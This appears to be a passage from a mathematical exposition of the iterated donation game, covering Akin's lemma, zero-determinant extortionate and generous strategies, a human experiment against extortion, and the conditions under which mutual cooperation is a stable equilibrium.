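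The donation game already has P = 0, so normalising only requires dividing every payoff by b − c. Some authors also add a constant to every payoff. This constant cancels in the copying rule if players compare average payoffs, as in the model of Tkadlec and colleagues, but not in every model.

Baek and colleagues set b = 1 and add c to every payoff, which gives R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + c and P = c. The gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, is then 1 − c, so their R = 1 is not the normalisation b − c = 1. In their Moran process, one randomly chosen individual dies at each step and another's offspring replaces it. The chance of being the parent is proportional to fitness, 1 + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection.

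Writing π for the payoff before the addition, the fitness is

1 + w(π + c) = (1 + wc)(1 + w′π), where w′ = w/(1 + wc).

The factor 1 + wc is the same for everyone and cancels when fitnesses are compared, so adding c has the same effect as weakening selection from w to w′. Baek and colleagues show results for w = 0.1 and w = 10. At c = 0.5, the first barely changes, to 0.095, while the second falls to 1.67. Converting to units of b − c halves the second value to 0.83. The constant is still necessary in their model at w = 10, because without it a cooperator who always met defectors would have a fitness of 1 − 5 = −4, and fitness cannot be negative if it is proportional to a probability.

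The constant cancels again in the limit of very weak selection. Baek and colleagues measure whether selection favours a strategy p by averaging

π(p, p) + π(p, q) − π(q, p) − π(q, q)

over its rivals q, where π(p, q) is the payoff of p against q. A constant enters twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, and a positive factor cannot change the sign of the average. The same strategies are therefore favoured on every scale.

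Nowak's main model is sensitive to added constants for another reason. Players compare their total payoffs, although some have played more games than others. Suppose each player chooses one partner, the role model plays three games, and the player who may copy the role model plays only one. Adding 1 to every payoff raises the role model's total by 3 and the other player's by 1. At β = 10, this adds 10 to the exponent in favour of copying, whatever the two strategies are. Setting P = 0 is therefore part of that model, and shifting the payoffs would add noise to imitation.

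### When one parameter is not enough

The normalisation fails at b = c because it would require dividing by zero. In that game, mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, and Nowak points out that no strategy, however long its memory, can make cooperation a best reply. Setting b = 1 instead puts this game at the endpoint c = 1, so that scale is better for studying what happens as the gain from cooperation disappears. If c is greater than b, b − c is negative, and dividing by it would reverse every comparison between payoffs.

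A single k also cannot describe two players with different costs and benefits. Suppose Ann's trip costs her 1 and is worth 3 to Ben, while Ben's trip costs him 2 and is worth 5 to Ann. Mutual cooperation earns Ann 4 and Ben 1. Making both gains equal to 1 requires dividing Ann's payoffs by 4 and leaving Ben's unchanged. Ann's normalised cost is then 1/4 and Ben's is 2.

Using a separate unit for each player preserves the equilibria, because each player compares only their own payoffs, but it changes comparisons between the players. Under mutual cooperation both normalised payoffs are 1, although Ann earns four times as much as Ben in the original units. If Ann enforces a slope of χ between the original payoffs, the slope between the normalised ones is χ/4. A model in which Ann and Ben copy whoever earns more would also give different results, so it needs a common unit and both pairs of costs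 and benefits.

Donations can also depend on who receives them. In *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, tit-for-tat players donate one multiple of c to unconditional cooperators and a second multiple to each other. Dividing by b removes one parameter from that model and leaves three: the ratio c/b and the two multiples.

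## Can one player fix the relation between the two payoffs?

Ann can choose four probabilities that make the two long-run payoffs satisfy a linear equation, such as π1 = 3π2, whatever Ben does. She cannot choose her own long-run payoff, because it depends on how often Ben cooperates. The proof only requires comparing how often Ann cooperates in one week with how often she cooperates in the next.

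### Akin's lemma

Let v(n) be the probabilities of the four outcomes in week n. Ann cooperates that week with probability v_CC(n) + v_CD(n). Her list gives the probability that she cooperates the week after:

p1 v_CC(n) + p2 v_CD(n) + p3 v_DC(n) + p4 v_DD(n).

Subtracting the first probability from the second gives the change from one week to the next:

(p1 − 1)v_CC(n) + (p2 − 1)v_CD(n) + p3 v_DC(n) + p4 v_DD(n).

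Now add up these changes over the first N weeks. Everything in between cancels, which leaves the probability that Ann cooperates in week N + 1 minus the probability that she cooperates in week 1. This difference lies between −1 and 1 however large N is, so dividing it by N gives a number that shrinks to zero. The long-run shares therefore satisfy

v · (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4) = 0.

This is Akin's lemma, which means that in the long run Ann stops cooperating as often as she starts. With the list (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) against tit-for-tat, the four outcomes made up 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2 of the weeks. Ann stops in 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.125 of all weeks and starts in 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.125.

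The argument doesn't depend on Ben's strategy, so he may remember the whole history or change his plan every week. Akin credits the proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), the preprint of their 2013 paper. Press and Dyson had needed a separate argument for opponents with long memories. They showed that for any such opponent, some memory-one opponent would give Ann the same payoff.

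The lemma also covers opponents against whom the average payoffs never settle. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) gives the example of a player who cooperates and defects in alternating blocks, each three times as long as the last. Akin's proof already allows for this case, although Ueda presents it as a gap in earlier work. Ueda's new result is a limit on how far payoffs can stray over any finite number of rounds.

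### When the possible payoffs form a line

The lemma restricts the shares of the four outcomes, but how much it restricts the payoffs depends on Ann's list. If she plays win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), the lemma gives v_CD = v_DD. In the normalised running example, where k = 0.5, the payoff pairs that Ben can bring about then fill a triangle. Its corners are (1, 1), where both always cooperate, (1.5, −0.5), where Ben always cooperates and Ann never does, and (−0.25, 0.75), where Ben always defects and Ann cooperates every other week.

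*Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) describes the region of payoff pairs that opponents can achieve against any memory-one strategy whose four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. It is the smallest convex region that contains the payoff pairs against 11 particular opponents, none of whom randomise. Eleven calculations are therefore enough to find the whole region, which is usually a polygon.

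For some strategies the polygon collapses to a line segment. Suppose that there are numbers A, B and g for which

(p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4) = A(R, S, T, P) + B(R, T, S, P) + g(1, 1, 1, 1).

Averaging both sides with the weights v gives 0 on the left, by Akin's lemma, and Aπ1 + Bπ2 + g on the right. Ann has therefore forced the linear relation Aπ1 + Bπ2 + g = 0 between the payoffs. Press and Dyson called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies because they make the numerator in the determinant formula zero.

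With the normalised donation payoffs, the condition becomes four equations:

p1 − 1 = A + B + g

p2 − 1 = −kA + (1 + k)B + g

p3 = (1 + k)A − kB + g

p4 = g

Adding the first and last gives p1 + p4 − 1 = A + B + 2g. Adding the middle two gives p2 + p3 − 1 = A + B + 2g. The equations therefore have a solution exactly when

p1 + p4 = p2 + p3.

The condition does not depend on the cost or benefit, so the same strategies are zero-determinant in every donation game. Every reactive strategy satisfies it because p1 = p3 and p2 = p4, which agrees with the earlier finding. Some non-reactive strategies, such as (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1), also satisfy it, but win-stay lose-shift and grim do not.

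In games with unequal gains from switching, whether a strategy is zero-determinant depends on the payoffs. For Axelrod's tournament payoffs, the condition is 2(p2 + p3) = 3p1 + p4 − 1. Press and Dyson's example (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) satisfies it but is not zero-determinant in a donation game. The appendix to *The Evolution of Extortion* gives the donation-game condition correctly, but its condition for general payoffs contains a misprint and fails for this example.

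"Repeat", (1, 1, 0, 0), meets the criterion, but A, B and g are all zero, so the relation it enforces is 0 = 0. Mixtures of "repeat" and tit-for-tat, which have the form (1, p2, 1 − p2, 0) with p2 below 1, enforce π1 = π2. This line has slope 1, and any number can serve as its baseline.

### Slope and baseline

Solving the four equations gives Aπ1 + Bπ2 + p4 = 0, where

A + B = p1 − p4 − 1 and A − B = (1 + p3 − p2)/(1 + 2k).

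In the form π1 − ℓ = χ(π2 − ℓ), the slope is χ = −B/A and the baseline is

ℓ = p4/(1 − p1 + p4).

For a fixed list of four probabilities, only the slope depends on k. The baseline is the strategy's payoff against itself, which equals its cooperation rate when b − c = 1. For a reactive strategy, this rate is the cooperativity found earlier.

The effect of k on the slope can be drastic. Here is the relation that (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) enforces in four donation games:

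| k | c/b | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | π1 = 3π2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | π1 = 7π2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | π2 = 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | π1 = −9π2 |

Ann behaves the same way in all four games. In the first two, Ben earns more by cooperating more. In the third, nothing he does affects his payoff, and in the fourth, he earns less by cooperating.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, point out that every unconditional strategy enforces a relation with a negative slope. If Ann always cooperates at k = 0.5, the relation is π1 − 1 = −3(π2 − 1), because each time Ben defects he gains 0.5 and she loses 1.5.

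### Extortion and generosity

An extortionate strategy has a slope above 1 and the payoff for mutual defection as its baseline. With the list (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) and k = 0.5, A + B = −0.4 and A − B = 0.8, so A = 0.2 and B = −0.6. Since p4 = 0, the relation is

π1 = 3π2.

If Ben always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 60% of weeks. She earns 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, and he earns 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4.

A generous strategy also has a slope above 1, but its baseline is the payoff for mutual cooperation. The list (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) has the same A and B as before, with p4 = 0.4, and enforces

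π1 − 1 = 3(π2 − 1).

If Ben always defects, Ann still cooperates in 40% of weeks, so she earns −0.2 and he earns 0.6. Compared with mutual cooperation, she loses 1.2 and he loses 0.4. A generous player like Ann takes the larger share of any loss, while an extortionate player takes the larger share of any gain.

The two lines are parallel, and Ben's behaviour determines where on them the players end up. In each pair below, Ann's payoff comes first:

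| Ben's strategy | Ann plays (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) | Ann plays (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.2 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 |
| Toss a coin every week | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Always defect | 0 and 0 | −0.2 and 0.6 |
| The same as Ann's | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Ben does best against either strategy by always cooperating. The extortionate strategy always earns at least as much as Ben, while the generous one never earns more than he does. But two extortionate players earn nothing against each other, and they meet more often as their strategy spreads through a population.

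Some papers use the inverse of the slope used here. Stewart and Plotkin put χ on the other side of the equation, so the slope of 3 in both examples is 1/3 in their notation, and a larger χ means less inequality rather than more. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen also use the inverse, because they plot the player's own payoff on the horizontal axis.

How much should an extortionate player demand? Against an unconditional cooperator, more is always better, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Against the generous strategy (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4), a larger demand lowers Ann's payoff, which is 2χ/(3χ − 1):

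| Ann's χ | Ann's payoff if Ben always cooperates | Ben's payoff if he always cooperates | Ann's payoff if Ben is generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Even an unlimited demand raises Ann's payoff against a cooperator by only a third. It also removes Ben's reason to cooperate, since he then earns 0 whether he always cooperates or always defects.

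Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, call opponents like those in the last column unbending. Against them, an extortionate player who wants a higher payoff has to move towards an equal split. Chen and Fu show that every zero-determinant strategy with χ above 1 and a baseline above P is unbending. Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only if S + T is less than 2P, which rules out donation games. They also find that extortionate players are guaranteed never to fall behind only if S + T is greater than 2P, as it is in donation games. If π1 = 3π2, player 1 falls behind only when both payoffs are negative, which can't happen in a donation game because the players' total payoff is never negative.

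Press and Dyson considered a different kind of opponent, an "evolutionary" player who adjusts their four probabilities in small steps to earn more, without thinking about why the other player behaves as they do. They simulated such a player against an extortionate strategy with χ = 5 and the tournament payoffs. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with the largest possible payoff, 3.94, while the adjusting player got 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens, but in the donation game Ben gives in to (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) because his payoff is 0.4 times his cooperation rate, so he earns more by cooperating more.

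If Ben realises that Ann could change her strategy, he can instead refuse to cooperate until she demands less, though this lowers both players' payoffs. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Refusing only makes sense if Ann is paying attention, because if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, Ben only hurts himself.

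### Setting the other player's payoff

If A = 0, Ann's payoff disappears from the relation and Ben's is fixed at the baseline, so π2 = ℓ. Strategies that do this are called equalizers. Akin credits Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund with describing them in a 1997 paper, before Press and Dyson did.

Generous tit-for-tat is an equalizer when its forgiveness x equals 1 − c/b. At k = 0.5 the list is (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3), which gives A + B = −2/3 and A − B = 2/3, so A = 0, B = −2/3 and π2 = 1. This x is the limit on forgiveness calculated earlier, at which Ben neither gains nor loses by staying at home.

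Fixing Ben's payoff does not protect Ann's. She earns 1 if he always cooperates and −1/3 if he always defects, while he earns 1 either way. Because he gains nothing by cooperating, an equalizer is a weak way to encourage cooperation.

A reactive strategy is an equalizer if p1 − p2 = c/b. In the running example, these strategies range from (1/3, 0, 1/3, 0), which holds Ben to 0, to generous tit-for-tat, which guarantees him 1. Other equalizers also respond to the player's own last move. One is (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2), the first of the two strategies that Nowak tested against random opponents. At k = 0.5, it gives every opponent exactly 0.5.

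Ann can't fix her own payoff in the same way. That would require B = 0, but B is half of (A + B) − (A − B). In a donation game A + B is never positive and A − B is never negative, so B is zero only if both are zero, which happens only for the strategy "repeat". Press and Dyson show that the same is true of every prisoner's dilemma, but that a player can fix the opponent's payoff at any value from P to R. Two players who know this could each set the other's payoff to R, and neither would then gain by defecting.

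### Shorter games and longer memories

The enforced relation concerns long-run averages, but Ueda's bound shows that it nearly holds after a moderate number of rounds. For (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0), 0.2 times the expected running total of π1 − 3π2 equals the change in Ann's probability of cooperating since the first week, which must lie between −1 and 1. The expected total is therefore always within 5 of zero, and after 100 weeks the expected average is within 0.05 of zero.

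If the game may end after any round, the relation also depends on the first move and on the probability δ of another round. Suppose Ann plays tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6 and opens with defection. She then repeats each of Ben's moves one round later, so her cooperation rate, weighted as the payoffs are, is 0.6 times his. The strategy (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) has the same effect in the long run, and Ann enforces π1 = 3π2 exactly. If she opens with cooperation instead, she enforces π1 − 1 = 3(π2 − 1). In this game, which has an expected length of 2.5 rounds, tit-for-tat is extortionate if it opens with defection and generous if it opens with cooperation.

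Ben's last move can change a strategy's probability of cooperating by at most 1, so fewer relations are possible in shorter games. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* gives the condition δ ≥ (b + χc)/(χb + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum δ is 0.6 for χ = 3 and 1 for χ = 1. An extortionate player can therefore enforce a very unequal split in a short game, but enforcing equal payoffs requires a game that never ends. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that this limitation applies to strategies of any complexity.

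Ann cannot enforce more relations by remembering more. If any strategy enforces a relation in a game with δ below 1, a strategy that uses only Ben's last move and the probability with which Ann last cooperated can enforce it too. In additive games such as the donation game, a reactive strategy is enough for any linear relation that Ann can enforce.

Exact control requires payoffs that depend only on the moves. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, add an internal cost for acting against one's own values. They prove that zero-determinant strategies then do not exist, although a player can still keep a weighted combination of the two payoffs above or below a chosen level.

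### Extortion against people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to these strategies. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. The payoffs per round were T = €0.50, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = €0. These are the tournament payoffs divided by ten, not the payoffs of a donation game.

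The program used one of four strategies. The extortionate ones opened with defection and the generous ones with cooperation:

| Strategy | χ | After CC, CD, DC and DD | Subjects | Program's payoff per round | If the subject always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 16 | €0.192 | €0.373 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 14 | €0.208 | €0.331 |
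| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 14 | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 16 | €0.237 | €0.300 |

The last column gives the long-run payoffs that theory predicts against a fully cooperative opponent. Strong extortion earned the least, about half of what it could have, although its predicted payoff was the highest.

The extortionate programs beat each of their human opponents, and the payoffs fell close to the predicted lines. Excluding the €10 participation fee, subjects earned about €0.13 per round against strong extortion and €0.28 against strong generosity, the same figures that the enforced relations predict from the programs' own payoffs. But the programs could not make subjects move up the lines, where both players earn more, and the programs' earnings depended on that. The two generous strategies together earned over 18% more than the two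 extortionate ones.

Subjects cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could be due to chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the subjects who faced extortionate programs had stopped cooperating altogether, compared with one in 30 of those who faced generous ones.

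Money does not explain the difference. Always cooperating instead of always defecting would have earned a subject about €0.09 more per round against strong extortion and €0.08 more against strong generosity. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. Cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a subject €0.011 per round and the strong extortioner €0.029. More than half of the subjects said afterwards that concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

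A simpler habit, usually copying the program's last move, could produce much of the same pattern. Across the experiment, subjects cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. Someone who responded with these probabilities to all four programs would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds against extortion and 63% against generosity. Most of the gap would thus appear even if nobody noticed or resented the extortion, because extortionate programs defect more and people who return defections then cooperate less.

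Subjects may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because the generous strategies were just as complicated and people learned to cooperate with them. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) gives this explanation more weight and reports the opposite ranking. The opportunity people have to learn may therefore affect which strategy earns more from them, but it does not affect the line that each strategy enforces.

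## When is mutual cooperation stable?

Mutual cooperation between Ann and Ben is stable if neither can earn more by doing something else. Their payoffs need not have any fixed relation. If Ann cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after CC, Ben can earn 1 per round on the normalised scale by cooperating too. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns Ben more than 1 per round.

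### The conditions

Apart from the opening move, three conditions on Ann's list decide the matter:

p1 = 1, (1 − p2)/p4 ≥ c/(b − c) and (1 − p2)/p3 ≥ c/b.

Akin proved them for every prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S, and LaPorte and colleagues give this version for the donation game. On the normalised scale the two inequalities become

k·p4 ≤ 1 − p2 and k·p3 ≤ (1 + k)(1 − p2).

After Ben exploits her, Ann stops cooperating with probability 1 − p2. Once she is defecting, she resumes with probability p3 if Ben cooperated and p4 if he did not. The more likely she is to resume, the higher 1 − p2 must be for mutual cooperation to be stable. The only exception is "Repeat", (1, 1, 0, 0), which satisfies both inequalities as 0 ≤ 0 but is not an equilibrium, because a player who opens with C and uses it never defects.

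The proof that the conditions suffice takes a few lines. Ben's long-run payoff is v_CC + (1 + k)v_CD − k v_DC, and the four shares add up to 1, so

π2 − 1 = k v_CD − (1 + k)v_DC − v_DD.

Compared with mutual cooperation, Ben gains k in each round in which he exploits Ann. He loses 1 + k when she exploits him and 1 when both defect. Akin's lemma with p1 = 1 limits how often he can exploit her:

(1 − p2)v_CD = p3 v_DC + p4 v_DD.

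Multiplying the equation for π2 − 1 by 1 − p2 and substituting gives

(1 − p2)(π2 − 1) = [k·p3 − (1 + k)(1 − p2)]v_DC + [k·p4 − (1 − p2)]v_DD.

The conditions mean that neither bracket is positive. The shares can't be negative, so π2 is at most 1 whenever p2 is below 1. Akin's lemma holds for every opponent, so Ben cannot do better by remembering more than one round.

To show that the conditions are also necessary, Akin uses two test opponents. If Ben always defects, the outcome DC never occurs and only the bracket with p4 matters. Ann's spells of cooperation last 1/(1 − p2) rounds on average, and Ben gains k in each round. Her spells of defection last 1/p4 rounds on average, and he loses 1 in each. Ben does better by defecting if k/(1 − p2) > 1/p4, that is, if k·p4 > 1 − p2.

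The other test opponent plays (0, 1, 1, 1), so he defects only after mutual cooperation. DD never occurs against him, and only the bracket with p3 matters. He gains k by defecting once, then cooperates until Ann cooperates again. She exploits him for (1 − p2)/p3 rounds on average, and he loses 1 + k in each. After one round of mutual cooperation, he defects again. If neither this cycle nor constant defection earns Ben more than 1, no other strategy does.

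### Testing the named strategies

| Strategy | Condition on p4 | Condition on p3 | Cooperative equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 1 + k | b > c |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 ≤ 1 | k ≤ 1 + k | b > c |
| Generous tit-for-tat | kx ≤ 1 − x | k ≤ (1 + k)(1 − x) | x ≤ 1 − c/b |
| Win-stay lose-shift | k ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 1 + k | b ≥ 2c |
| Firm But Fair, with p4 = 2/3 | 2k/3 ≤ 1 | k ≤ 1 + k | b ≥ 5c/3 |
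| Always cooperate | k ≤ 0 | k ≤ 0 | Never |

If Ann plays tit-for-tat, Ben gains k, the cost of cooperating, by defecting once. To return to mutual cooperation, he must then cooperate while Ann defects, and he loses 1 + k in that round. He ends up 1 worse off, whatever the value of k. If Ann plays grim, he gains k once and loses 1 in every later round.

For generous tit-for-tat, both conditions give the limit on forgiveness found earlier, x = 1 − c/b. At this limit, Ben loses as much from the expected retaliation as he gains by defecting.

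Against win-stay lose-shift, Ben again gains k by defecting once. Ann defects in the next round and returns to cooperation only if he defects in that round too. That round of mutual defection lowers his payoff by 1, so he gains overall if k is greater than 1. Mutual cooperation under win-stay lose-shift is therefore stable only if k is at most 1, which means the benefit must be at least twice the cost. If Ben always defects, he exploits Ann every other round and averages (1 + k)/2, which is 0.75 in the running example, where k = 0.5, and 1.5 when k = 2.

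When b is less than 2c, win-stay lose-shift can be made stable by cooperating less often after mutual defection. The strategy (1, 0, 0, p4) is an equilibrium if p4 is at most 1/k. At k = 2, for example, a player can cooperate with probability 1/2 after each DD. Recovery is then slower. If both players use this strategy, they take seven rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation after a single mistake, compared with two for ordinary win-stay lose-shift.

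Unconditional cooperation fails because Ben gains k in every round by defecting and loses nothing.

Tit-for-tat passes the test easily, but the test only covers players who never make mistakes. Akin calculates how long cooperation takes to return after one player defects by accident. For two generous tit-for-tat players the average is 1/x rounds, so 1.5 rounds at x = 2/3 and three at x = 1/3. At x = 0 the strategy is tit-for-tat, and cooperation never returns without another mistake. More forgiveness speeds up recovery but also reduces the loss from defecting deliberately. In the running example, Ben loses 1 by deliberately defecting once against tit-for-tat, 0.5 at x = 1/3 and nothing at x = 2/3.

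Grim and tit-for-tat pass for every k, so some memory-one strategy can support cooperation however little the players gain from it. But fewer strategies pass as k grows. Among strategies with p1 = 1 and the other three probabilities drawn at random, 71% pass at k = 0.5, 46% at k = 1, 21% at k = 2 and 0.3% at k = 99.

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, extend the conditions to games that continue with probability δ. On the normalised scale, a strategy that opens with C and has p1 = 1 is an equilibrium if

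δk·p4 + (1 − δ)k ≤ δ(1 − p2) and δk·p3 + (1 − δ)k ≤ δ(1 + k)(1 − p2).

Both conditions are easiest to satisfy when p2, p3 and p4 are all 0, as in grim, so if grim cannot support cooperation, no memory-one strategy can. Grim needs δ to be at least c/b, the threshold found earlier for tit-for-tat. Win-stay lose-shift needs δ to be at least k, which is 1/2 in the running example. The limit on generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness becomes 1 − c/(δb), which at δ = 0.9 is 0.63 instead of 0.67.

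### Partners and other equilibria

Glynatsi and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it is never the first to defect and is a best reply to itself. Any strategy that passes the test and opens with cooperation is therefore a partner. Akin calls a strategy "good" if, in addition, any opponent who earns R against it leaves its user with R as well. He proves that this happens exactly when both inequalities are strict. Hilbe and colleagues reserve "partner" for good strategies and call the weaker kind "mild partners".

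Generous tit-for-tat at its limit, x = 1 − c/b, is a partner but not good. It is an equalizer, so Ben still earns R, at Ann's expense, if he always defects. Win-stay lose-shift has the same weakness at b = 2c and with Axelrod's tournament payoffs, where an unconditional defector alternately earns 5 and 1, averaging R = 3.

Stewart and Plotkin list generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift as good without qualification. However, their inequalities exclude generous tit-for-tat at the limit and admit win-stay lose-shift only if b > 2c. Their simulations satisfy this condition, with b = 3 and c = 1.

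When cooperation fails, the user of a good strategy may earn more or less than the opponent. If Ann plays grim and Ben plays (0, 1, 1, 1), he defects once and then cooperates forever, while she defects forever. In the running example, she averages 1.5 and he averages −0.5. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, never earns more than its opponent. Hilbe and colleagues call such strategies submissive. In an endless game, being submissive requires p1 = 1 and p2 + p3 ≥ 1.

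Many equilibria are not cooperative at all. Lesigang and colleagues find every reactive strategy that is a best reply to itself in an additive game. Since Ben's payoff against a reactive Ann is linear in his cooperation rate, a strategy can be a best reply to itself only if it avoids the worse of the two moves when it meets itself, or if both moves earn the same. In the donation game this leaves three families:

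| Family | Condition | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | p1 = 1 and p2 ≤ 1 − c/b | From tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat with x = 2/3 |
| Defecting equilibria | p2 = 0 and p1 ≤ c/b | From always defect to (1/3, 0, 1/3, 0) |
| Equalizers | p1 − p2 = c/b | From (1/3, 0, 1/3, 0) to generous tit-for-tat with x = 2/3 |

The three families form one continuous path in the square of reactive strategies, from always defect to tit-for-tat. Along the equalizer section, two players who use the same strategy can each earn anything from 0 to 1.

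### Strategies that never fall behind

A player may care more about beating the opponent than about earning R. A competitive strategy never earns less than its opponent. Hilbe and colleagues show that a memory-one strategy has this property in an endless game if

p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1,

again setting "repeat" and other lists with p2 = 1 aside. If the game may end, a competitive strategy must also open with defection, and the limit on p2 + p3 rises to 1/δ.

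Akin's lemma proves this too. With p4 = 0 it reads

p3 v_DC = (1 − p1)v_CC + (1 − p2)v_CD.

Since p3 is at most 1 − p2, the left side is at most (1 − p2)v_DC. The right side is at least (1 − p2)v_CD. Ann therefore exploits Ben at least as often as he exploits her, so her payoff minus his, (1 + 2k)(v_DC − v_CD), can't be negative.

Two opponents again show that the conditions are necessary. If p4 is positive, an unconditional defector keeps exploiting Ann. If p4 is 0 but p2 + p3 is greater than 1, an opponent who cooperates only after mutual defection earns more than Ann. Each time he cooperates, Ann exploits him once, and he then exploits her for p3/(1 − p2) rounds on average, which is more than one.

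Always defect, grim, tit-for-tat and extortionate strategies such as (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) are all competitive. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift are not, because their p4 is positive. A competitive strategy need not be an equilibrium. For example, two players who both use (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) each earn 0, but either could earn 0.4 in the running example by switching to unconditional cooperation.

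Grim and tit-for-tat are competitive strategies as well as partners. In an endless game, the lists that are both are those of the form (1, p2, p3, 0) with p2 + p3 ≤ 1, except "repeat", provided the player opens with C. They fill a triangle with corners at tit-for-tat, grim and "repeat". *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) calls strategies that are both "friendly rivals" and notes that tit-for-tat and trigger strategies such as grim can qualify when players make no mistakes. Every list in the triangle has p4 = 0, so two players using these strategies keep defecting once both defect in the same round.

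Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that no strategy can be both a partner and competitive in a game with a finite expected length. A partner has to open with C to get R against itself, while a competitive strategy has to open with D to avoid losing the first round to a defector.

### Neutral drift

Some alternatives may earn exactly as much as an equilibrium strategy, which matters when strategies spread through a population by imitation or inheritance. An evolutionarily stable strategy must do strictly better than every rare mutant. No cooperative strategy in the repeated donation game is evolutionarily stable if players never make mistakes.

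Suppose that everyone plays tit-for-tat and a few players switch to unconditional cooperation. Everyone still cooperates in every round and earns 1, so selection neither favours nor opposes the newcomers, and their share can rise by chance (neutral drift). This can happen with any partner strategy, because partners always cooperate with unconditional cooperators. More generally, Lesigang and colleagues prove that in additive games, any strategy is a best reply to a reactive equilibrium strategy if it uses only the moves that the equilibrium strategy uses against itself.

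Unconditional cooperators then open the way for defectors. If they make up a share y of a tit-for-tat population, a rare defector averages (1 + k)y, which is more than 1 once y exceeds 1 − c/b. More forgiving populations need less drift, because defectors also earn something from the original strategy. In the running example:

| Original strategy | Always defect earns against it | Share of unconditional cooperators above which defectors gain | Rounds to recover from one mistake |
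|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 2/3 | No recovery |
| Generous tit-for-tat, x = 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.75 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, x = 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

García and van Veelen call this two-step process an indirect invasion. They report that mutants can use it to lead a population out of any Nash equilibrium when the game is likely enough to continue. Allowing more sophisticated strategies does not prevent this, because it also allows more mutants.

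Good strategies are neutrally stable, a weaker kind of stability in which no rare mutant does better than the original strategy. A mutant that earns less than 1 against a good strategy is at a disadvantage while it is rare. If a mutant earns exactly 1, the good strategy also earns 1, and the mutant cannot average more than 1 against itself. Either kind of mutant can spread only by chance.

Partners that are not good lack even this protection. Against generous tit-for-tat with x = 2/3, a defector earns 1, the same as residents earn against each other. But against defectors, generous tit-for-tat earns −1/3 and always defect earns 0. Defectors therefore have an advantage even when rare, although the population is in a Nash equilibrium.

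Constant defection can be displaced too. In an endless game, tit-for-tat earns 0 against defectors, the same as they earn against each other, but 1 against itself, so it can spread from small numbers. If the game may end, tit-for-tat's first-round loss to defectors puts it at a disadvantage while it is rare. In their 2018 paper, Hilbe and colleagues describe how suspicious tit-for-tat can get round this. It opens with defection, so in a population of defectors it is indistinguishable from constant defection and can drift in. Once it is common, more cooperative strategies can take over.

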